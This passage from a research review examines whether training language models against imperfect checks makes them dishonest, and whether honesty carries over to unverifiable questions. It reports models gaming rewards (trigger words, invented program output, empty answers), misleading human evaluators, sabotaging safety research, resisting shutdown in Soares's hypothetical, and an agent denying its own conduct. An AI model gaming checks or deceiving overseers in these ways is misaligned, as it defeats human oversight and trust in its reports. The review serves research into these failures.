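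Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) make the optimists' case in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They also trained models to write Python, and sometimes reversed the verdict on every attempt in a group of attempts at the same problem. When they reversed 20 percent of groups, the average score of Alibaba's Qwen3 8B was within 1 point of its score without reversals. When they reversed 30 percent, it was about 2 points lower. The uncertainty is larger than these differences. At 20 percent, the data are consistent with anything from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

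Reversing a whole group is a fairly mild kind of noise. It reverses the direction of the group's push on the model without changing its size, so with 20 percent of groups reversed, the average push still points the right way, at 0.8 − 0.2 = 60 percent of its original strength. When Plesner and colleagues instead reversed 10 percent of individual verdicts, the best scores fell by 3 to 5 points. They also replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether the code would pass. A judge with 30 billion parameters gave a best score of 0.871, close to the 0.900 from real tests, but one with four billion gave only 0.704. Each of these results comes from a single run, and the researchers note that their artificial noise doesn't represent lasting blind spots.

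Other experiments found similar tolerance. In one that Gupta and Joshi describe, a Qwen model reached 72.0 percent on a mathematics test after training with rewards reversed for 40 percent of the questions, compared with 75.9 percent without noise. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30 percent noise, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, which may make noise look less harmful than it is. One Qwen model gained 21.4 points on the same test from completely random rewards, and 29.1 from correct ones. Researchers still dispute the reason, but one suggestion is that the model had already seen many of the test questions.

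### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Now suppose the check accepts any answer that contains the word "Certainly", and 5 percent of wrong answers happen to contain it before training. A tester who measured f at that point would get the same figure as for random errors. But training rewards every answer that contains the word, so the model uses it more often. Once every answer contains it, the check accepts all wrong answers, so f is 100 percent, J is zero, and the model can learn nothing more from the reward.

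Egashira and colleagues ran this experiment on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They started with an exact check and added one flaw at a time. With the exact check, the trained model got 85.6 percent of the sums right.

| Flaw added to the exact check | Result of training |
|---|---|
| Random errors | Slower learning, usually with similar final accuracy |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | Slower learning while the model drops the format |
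| Accepts wrong answers that are close | Stalls, with almost every answer accepted by about step 50 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Stalls at 64.3% right |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | Falls to 0.6% right |

The two words did such different damage because of what the model wrote with them. It put "Certainly!" at the start of an answer and then did the sum as before. To use "python", it wrote a short program and made up the output, for instance −33.054 where the answer was 79.637. The loss of accuracy depended on how often the word appeared at first, multiplied by the extra reward that answers containing it earned. When the check accepted the word only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it.

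The starting error rate predicted the outcome poorly. In one comparison, training collapsed with a check that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer. It only stalled with a check that accepted them on both sides, even though that check made more errors.

Ordinary checks have flaws like these too. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge model that tended to approve answers opening with phrases such as "Thought Process:". After a model was trained against this judge, 94 percent of its outputs consisted of that phrase. With another judge, five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly because the model learned to submit empty answers. The theorem that learnable mistakes make a model dishonest applies to perfectly optimized models, but in these experiments ordinary training was enough for small models to exploit a judge's mistakes.

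But models don't learn to exploit every consistent flaw during training. Incomplete test suites for short Python programs raised one model's training reward by 8.4 points while its accuracy on new problems hardly changed, and the amount of wrong code the suites accepted did not keep growing over 800 training steps. A flaw does the most damage when the model can find it and reproduce it. Errors in an answer key are usually less dangerous because the model can't cause them, but they still do harm. When researchers replaced 10 percent of a key with the model's own wrong answers, its accuracy on mathematics fell by 1.5 points, and when they replaced the whole key, it fell by 9.8 points.

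Developers can repair a flaw they know about, or use an exact check part of the time. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, using the exact check on every tenth step turned a stall into a delay. Preventing a collapse required it on every second step, and even then the model kept using the trigger. Another group retrained a judge to reject the tricks that models had found, which prevented all the collapses the group had seen. A new search then found other tricks that fooled the retrained judge 9 to 31 percent of the time.

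### Optimizing against a reward model

OpenAI researchers had studied the difference between noise and bias in 2022, for reward models trained on preferences. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, they considered a proxy score equal to the gold score X plus independent noise Z. If both follow a normal distribution, the gold score rises on average by

(gain in the proxy score) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

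If the gold score X and the noise Z vary equally, half of any gain in the proxy score is real, so the proxy exaggerates the improvement but the gold score never falls. In the experiments, the gold score rose and then fell, so this kind of noise could not be the whole explanation. The researchers mainly blamed patterns that stop holding under strong optimization. For example, a proxy might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and then keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

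They fitted a curve for each way of optimizing. With d as the distance between the optimized model and the original, the gold score R follows

- R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling;
- R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much the probabilities of the model's outputs have changed. The constant α determines the early gains, and β determines how quickly they turn into losses. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2 with a gold score of 1, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. Picking the best of about 22,000 gives d = 3 and a higher proxy score, but the gold score falls to 0.75.

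The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they could withstand more optimization. But the experiments did not account for any difference between the gold model's judgements and what people want.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits some newer methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* tested random errors in the preference data and found that even with 33.6 percent of the labels reversed, the best achievable gold score still grew with the amount of data in roughly the same way. Its theory also implies that the safe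 Kullback–Leibler divergence grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each doubling of the data allows about the same small amount of extra optimization.

### When people are the check

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this kind of training also makes people worse at judging answers. Their models answered questions about stories or wrote programs. The reward came from a model of human judgements or, for programs, from the two easiest tests. Thirty-five people with reading experience had three minutes to judge each answer about a story, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run on their own tests. The researchers knew the right answers.

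| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training | Rise in overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, model of judgements on this task | 41.0% | 65.1% | 6.0 points |
| Stories, model of general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 14.3 points |

The models' accuracy barely improved, so people were mostly approving more wrong answers. The trained models invented more convincing evidence about the stories. Their programs were harder to read, and faulty ones often passed every test the students wrote. When training instead rewarded actual correctness, accuracy rose and wrong answers misled people much less often.

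But the story experiments had a serious problem. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the code cut stories of about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88 percent of the shortened stories didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story. Training could therefore hardly teach the model to answer correctly, though it could still teach it to sound convincing.

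Chandna and colleagues repeated the version with general chatbot preferences, using a newer model that reasoned before answering and giving both models the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent as the reward increased. They attribute the original result entirely to the missing text, but their control experiment doesn't quite support this. When they shortened the stories again and kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy didn't fall as the reward rose. The newer model or the added reasoning must therefore explain part of the difference.

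*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, was published with a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say that common training software often shortens texts, and that they withheld the stories from the reward model to imitate people with no time to read them. Imitating such people is a fair reason to limit what the evaluator sees, but not to hide the story from the model that has to answer.

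The critics did not repeat the tests with people or the programming experiment. The code also cut off about 30 percent of the programming problems, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result. So Wen and colleagues did produce models that fooled people more often, and the programming result is the stronger evidence that ordinary training can do this. The story results mainly show what happens when a reward can favour persuasive answers but not correct ones.

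### Measuring a check before and after training

Most published error rates come from a fixed set of answers that nobody optimized against the check. To settle the disagreement, researchers would have to measure a check's error rates on a model's own answers before and after training the model hard against that check. They would use questions whose correct answers they know but have withheld from the check. Optimists should expect f to stay low, and sceptics should expect it to climb as training continues.

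Researchers would have to measure s as well. Suppose training raises the share of right answers from 10 to 50 percent but raises f from 5 to 50 percent. The model is then five times as accurate, yet only 67 percent of the accepted answers are right, down from 69 percent.

Gupta and Joshi recommend much the same measurements for all studies of this kind. They want researchers to report both kinds of error on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training, and to track an exact reward alongside the one used for training. They also recommend testing more than one family of models, on questions written after the models' training data ends.

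Existing results suggest that the amount of error a check can contain will differ from check to check. In one study of medical answers, a judge credited answers for each criterion they met. With a weak judge, the share of new credits that were wrong grew from 39 to 65 percent during training, but there was no such trend with a strong judge. The judge in OpenAI's word-count experiment also got worse. In a comparison without reinforcement learning, a check with no answer key caught 68 percent of the wrong answers from weaker models but only 17 percent of those from stronger ones.

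That last result suggests repeating the test with more capable models, because a check that works against a weak model may fail against a strong one. When the OpenAI researchers compared models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, the gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the original model, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. They had expected the larger model to exploit their reward model sooner. This is mildly encouraging, but they compared only two sizes and thought neither model was capable enough to manipulate the score deliberately.

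## Second point of disagreement: whether honesty carries over to questions nobody can check

A developer with a perfect answer key could train a model on a million questions like the one about the 2020 poverty rate and never reward a false answer. But the key wouldn't cover everything users ask, such as questions about bison and broccoli or whether the model checked a citation. Friedl and colleagues proved that training on perfect feedback may still produce a model that is dishonest elsewhere, but they didn't prove how likely this is. Training on checkable questions might teach a model to say what it believes on any subject, even though learning poverty statistics won't help it judge whether a diet works.

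Training on one question affects the answers to others because they all come from the same network. Bottman and Oblomkov use a standard approximation to estimate how much. For each question, let g be the gradient, a list showing how strongly each of the network's internal numbers affects the log-odds of the honest answer (the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is its probability). A training step on question i then changes the log-odds on question j by about

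η × Pᵢ × (gᵢ · gⱼ).

Here η sets the speed of training, and Pᵢ is how hard the step pushes towards the honest answer on question i. The product gᵢ · gⱼ is found by multiplying the matching entries of the two lists and adding the results. Suppose the network had only two internal numbers and gᵢ = (2, 1). If gⱼ = (1, 1), the product is 3, so the model also becomes more honest on question j. If gⱼ = (1, −2), the product is 0 and nothing carries over. If gⱼ = (−1, 0), the product is −2 and the model becomes less honest on question j.

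Optimists expect honesty to carry over even to very different subjects, because they think the same parts of the network turn beliefs into statements whatever the topic. Sceptics think the network may instead be carrying over a habit of giving answers the evaluator accepts.

### Reasons to expect it

One argument is that honesty is simpler than pleasing the evaluator, because a model that does the latter also has to predict what the evaluator will approve of. If training tends to produce the smaller change to a model, it should produce honesty first. This is more an intuition than a result, and it could fail for an AI like the one Christiano and colleagues imagined, which represents a room atom by atom.

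Another argument is that models don't have to learn honesty from scratch. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues describe a theory called the persona selection model in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. In this theory, pretraining teaches a language model to imitate many characters, some of them honest, and later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. If rewarding honest answers about statistics strengthens an honest character, the model should also become more honest about diets and its own conduct.

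Beren Millidge makes a broader claim in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), an essay arguing that AI systems will learn to judge outcomes by human values more easily than they will learn to bring those outcomes about. He gives five reasons:

- Reward models are often just a small layer on top of the main model, yet they work well.
- A system that is unsure whether an outcome is good can assume that it is bad and usually do fine. Acting well under uncertainty is much harder.
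- In theory and in everyday life, checking is often easier than producing, as with proofs.
- People are much better at criticizing outcomes than at achieving them.
- Young children know what they want long before they can get it.

Millidge adds that people discuss their values constantly, so a model learns a lot about those values from ordinary text. He also warns that a reward model may have flaws that a stronger model finds by optimizing directly against it, as happened in several of the experiments on faulty checks.

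### Reasons to doubt it

The same arguments can support the sceptics. Pretraining text contains honest characters, but also flatterers, press officers and people who repeat what everyone around them thinks. A model trained on that text can already predict well what a typical reader would accept, so it may need to learn very little more to please an evaluator. And in the example of the engineer who misses some bugs, pleasing the evaluator always earned at least as much reward as honesty.

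Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2022 that capabilities generalize further than alignment, the opposite of Millidge's claim. Like Yudkowsky, he thinks training teaches good reasoning more reliably than good aims. He compares good reasoning to a well that systems slide into from many directions, and sees no similar well for the aims developers intend.

Soares's main example is evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had more surviving children, but it did so by giving them hunger and a desire for sex, not a wish to spread their genes. When people became clever enough to understand evolution, they didn't adopt its "goal" but invented condoms. Soares expects something similar from AI, a "sharp left turn" in which a system becomes competent far outside its training and its good behaviour turns out to have been shallow. In his fictional example, a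 company called OpenMind trains an AI to accept being shut down in video games and to answer moral questions correctly, and concludes that alignment is easy. After the turn, the AI reasons as well as ever but starts to resist being shut down.

The comparison with evolution is weak in at least one respect, because developers, unlike natural selection, can state their aim, test a model and change the training. Soares accepts that this foresight gives them a better chance than it had. His prediction is also hard to test now. It concerns systems more capable than any he had seen, and he writes that most of the warning signs he expects have already appeared.

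Millidge and Soares disagree less than their slogans suggest. Millidge mostly argues that a capable model will understand what people value. Soares doesn't deny that a model can learn to answer moral questions, but he doesn't find this reassuring, since understanding an aim is different from having it. Greater capability should therefore improve a model's beliefs and its understanding of what an honest answer would be, but experiments have to test separately whether it gives that answer.

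### Students that outgrow their teachers

In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a way to study the problem with existing models. A weak model stands in for the human evaluator and labels examples, often wrongly. A stronger model trains on those labels, and researchers check its answers against a key that neither model saw. The stronger model will end up no better than the weak one if it copies its mistakes, but if it already has much of the knowledge needed to answer correctly, the flawed labels may be enough to bring that knowledge out.

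Researchers usually report the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

where the ceiling is the student's score after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60 percent, the ceiling is 80 and the student reaches 75, it has recovered 0.75 of the gap.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a teacher model with half a billion parameters and a student model with four billion. The main task was to pick the better of two chatbot replies. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and recovered at most 0.23 of the gap. The team then gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which ran their own experiments and shared their findings. After five days and about $18,000, their best method recovered 0.97. Another method recovered 0.93. It used Burns and colleagues'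 2022 unsupervised probe and gave more weight to examples on which the probe and the teacher agreed.

According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method also recovered 0.94 of the gap on judging mathematical solutions and 0.47 on judging code. The second-best method recovered 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance.

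These results show that a strong model can learn the right answers from a teacher that makes many mistakes, at least when both models are small. But the Claude agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see their score against the answer key, so they chose their methods using information that is missing for a question nobody can check. Some also found shortcuts. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher, and the researchers disqualified it. None of the tasks measured honesty, and a student could do very well on the chat task just by learning what people prefer.

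### From easy questions to hard ones

Developers can also train a model on easy questions that people can mark correctly and hope that it does better on hard ones. Several papers from 2024, including Peter Hase and colleagues' *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, reported that this works. More recent work suggests that it depends on how much the questions have in common. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained Qwen models on 802 of the simpler problems in its collection. Nearly every training method improved performance on harder problems of the same form, but when the same kind of procedure appeared in a different form, the benefit was close to zero or negative.

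In most of these tests, no other feature is prominent enough for a method to pick up instead of the truth. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) added one in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of solutions to school mathematics problems, one right and one wrong, with a note that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. They tried to elicit the right choice with various prompts and probes, including a probe fitted only on very easy statements about which of two numbers is larger. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one of the solutions usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2, so the model's representation of what someone else thinks seems unusually likely to be picked up instead of the truth.

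The methods did worse on political statements. Each statement had one label for accuracy and another for political leaning, and the two were unrelated. When the researchers asked for accuracy, nearly every method's verdicts matched the political leaning labels better than the accuracy labels.

The easy-question probe had one clear success. With the larger Llama 3.1 70B, it ranked a harmless series of computer commands above a malicious one 87 percent of the time, while no other method got above 75 percent when nearly all the training examples were harmless. With the 8B model, it did so only 67 percent of the time. Perhaps larger models represent truth in a way that carries over better, but this is only one comparison.

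The methods also assigned almost as much confidence to their verdicts on political opinions, which have no agreed answer, as to those on mathematics. A user who asked about the bison-and-broccoli study would need to know that the experts disagree, and these methods probably wouldn't show that. Combining methods only partly helped. Canavan and colleagues tested ways of getting answers from models without retraining them, so their results leave open whether training on easy questions would make a model honest about hard ones.

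### Seven ways to fail at seeking the truth

Honesty, like related virtues, may not be a single skill. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* defines truth-seeking as a model's ability to challenge its own beliefs by reasoning. One of its examples is an imaginary chatbot in 1543 that has learned mostly from church texts. When asked about Copernicus, the chatbot answers that the Earth doesn't go around the Sun, because the Pope says otherwise. The chatbot is honest, since it believes its answer, but it isn't seeking the truth.

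The study lists seven ways to fall short: hiding confusion behind technical detail, avoiding anything that might offend, repeating common wisdom, confirmation bias, reasoning towards the user's opinion, holding inconsistent beliefs, and making claims too vague to test. It found workable measures for six. It then trained models on one measure and tested them on others. About half the time, training did nothing or made the model worse, and it never improved forecasting accuracy. Only two pairs of measures showed clear transfer, both within a single subject area. In a separate comparison of prompts, models' accuracy at forecasting under a given prompt did not correlate with their accuracy at reviewing academic papers under the same prompt.

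There were partial exceptions. One experiment rewarded the model for the share of points in a human-written answer that it also mentioned. This produced large gains on other subjects and measures, apparently because the model learned to reason for longer. Rewarding forecasts with the Brier score also made models somewhat less eager to avoid offence. But training with the first reward and then the second worked poorly.

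The study describes its results as stage-setting, not conclusive. Poor measures may explain some of the missing transfer, since its best automatic judge had a correlation of only about 0.6 with human ratings. The results also don't settle the question about honesty because, like the chatbot of 1543, a model could honestly report its beliefs on every subject without being good at improving them. They give more reason to doubt that truthfulness carries over, since even a model whose honesty carries over completely may repeat a popular mistake about nutrition that it believes.

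### When a little training changes a lot

Narrow training can have surprisingly broad effects. Jagadeesh and colleagues review experiments from 2025 in which models trained to write insecure code began to give harmful advice and behave deceptively in unrelated conversations. In another experiment, models learned to exploit flaws in their reward and, at about the same point in training, started trying to sabotage safety research. The usual explanation is that training strengthened a bad character, which then shaped the models' behavior generally.

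Jagadeesh and colleagues, at OpenAI, tested whether the same thing works in a good direction. They had a language model write difficult conversations in 12 fields, designed around 15 traits such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about risks. They made these conversations 5 percent of a model's reinforcement learning and rewarded it for showing the traits. They gave a second model only ordinary training, with the same amount of computing power. On 53 tests unlike the training conversations, including MASK, the first model did better on 44, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points, and significantly worse on 3.

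In a stricter version, a model trained only on conversations about health improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. For example, its score for not cheating on impossible programming tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40 out of 1. When the researchers kept the original set of conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead, they found no significant improvement on any of the ten tests they compared, so the reward must have made the difference. The trained model refused more often, in 23.9 percent of its test answers against 13.2 percent. But it scored higher on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers compared only the questions that both models answered.

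This is the best evidence so far that good behaviour can spread from one subject to others. It is weaker evidence about honesty where nobody can check, because all 53 tests have some way of scoring answers. A model that had got better at working out what graders want would also improve on many of them. The researchers also found only a weak average correlation, about 0.11, between scores on different alignment tests across OpenAI's models. If a single honest or dishonest character controlled how a model behaved on all of them, the correlation should be much higher.

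Broad effects also make faulty checks more harmful, because a model rewarded for a trick may become less honest in general. One remedy is to tell the model during training that it should misbehave, which makes it less likely to misbehave later when it isn't told to.

### Training on belief and training on truth

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) separated truth from belief in the training. They trained GPT-4.1 on 385 simple factual questions, each appearing once with a correct answer and once with a false one. In both versions, the model then said honestly whether its answer was true. After training, they gave it long tasks with a secret objective, such as getting a user's email address, and told it to keep the objective confidential. It had always denied having such an objective before training, but now it nearly always admitted it and almost never confessed to an objective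 it didn't have.

They built a second set of training examples to find out what had carried over, using very hard questions that GPT-4.1 always got wrong, mostly by giving the same wrong answer. They took this answer to be its belief. One group of examples taught the model to call its answers true or false according to the correct answer key. The other taught it to call an answer true if it matched its own mistaken belief. The tendency to admit secret objectives mostly disappeared when the examples followed the correct key, but most of it came back when they followed the model's own beliefs.

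Even a perfectly accurate answer key may be a poor way to teach honesty on questions the model gets wrong, because it rewards the model for contradicting what it believes. On easy questions, the model usually believes the truth, so the same key can reward both accuracy and honesty. This suggests that developers who want honesty to carry over to questions nobody can check should train for honesty on questions whose answers the model already knows, and use harder questions to improve its knowledge.

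The experiment's secret objectives came from written instructions, but a model that had developed an aim of its own during training might be unable to describe it. The training also made GPT-4.1 less likely to follow system instructions that conflicted with the user's (61 percent of the time instead of 72), so some of its openness may have been disobedience. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that, outside the laboratory, one of its agents had falsely denied its own conduct.

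### A test that could settle it

Researchers could test carry-over directly by training a model on easy questions and then asking hard ones for which the honest answer and the answer that pleases the evaluator differ. It could work like this:

1. Collect hard questions whose answers are known but which evaluators predictably get wrong, such as programs with a well-hidden bug or popular misconceptions about medicine.
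2. Before training, find out what the model believes by asking in neutral terms, as MASK does, and keep the questions it consistently gets right.
3. Train the model only on easy questions, where the key, the model's belief and the evaluators all agree.
4. Ask the hard questions, make it clear who will judge the answers, and count how often the model gives its own answer and how often it gives the evaluators'.

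A second copy of the model, trained on the evaluators' labels, mistakes included, would show how a model behaves when it learns to please them. If the first copy gave the answer it believed on 90 of 100 hard questions and the second did so on only 30, training on easy questions would have preserved honesty on the hard ones. If both copies gave the evaluators' answer most of the time, the sceptics would be right about training on easy questions.

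The model's neutral answers in the second step could also be attempts to please, so a probe fitted before training would provide a second measure of belief. Researchers would also have to repeat the test with harder questions and more capable models, because Soares predicts that honesty will fail only after a large gain in capability. Forecasts could extend the test to questions nobody can answer yet. The researchers would record the model's probabilities and the evaluators' expectations for several hundred events, then wait for the results.
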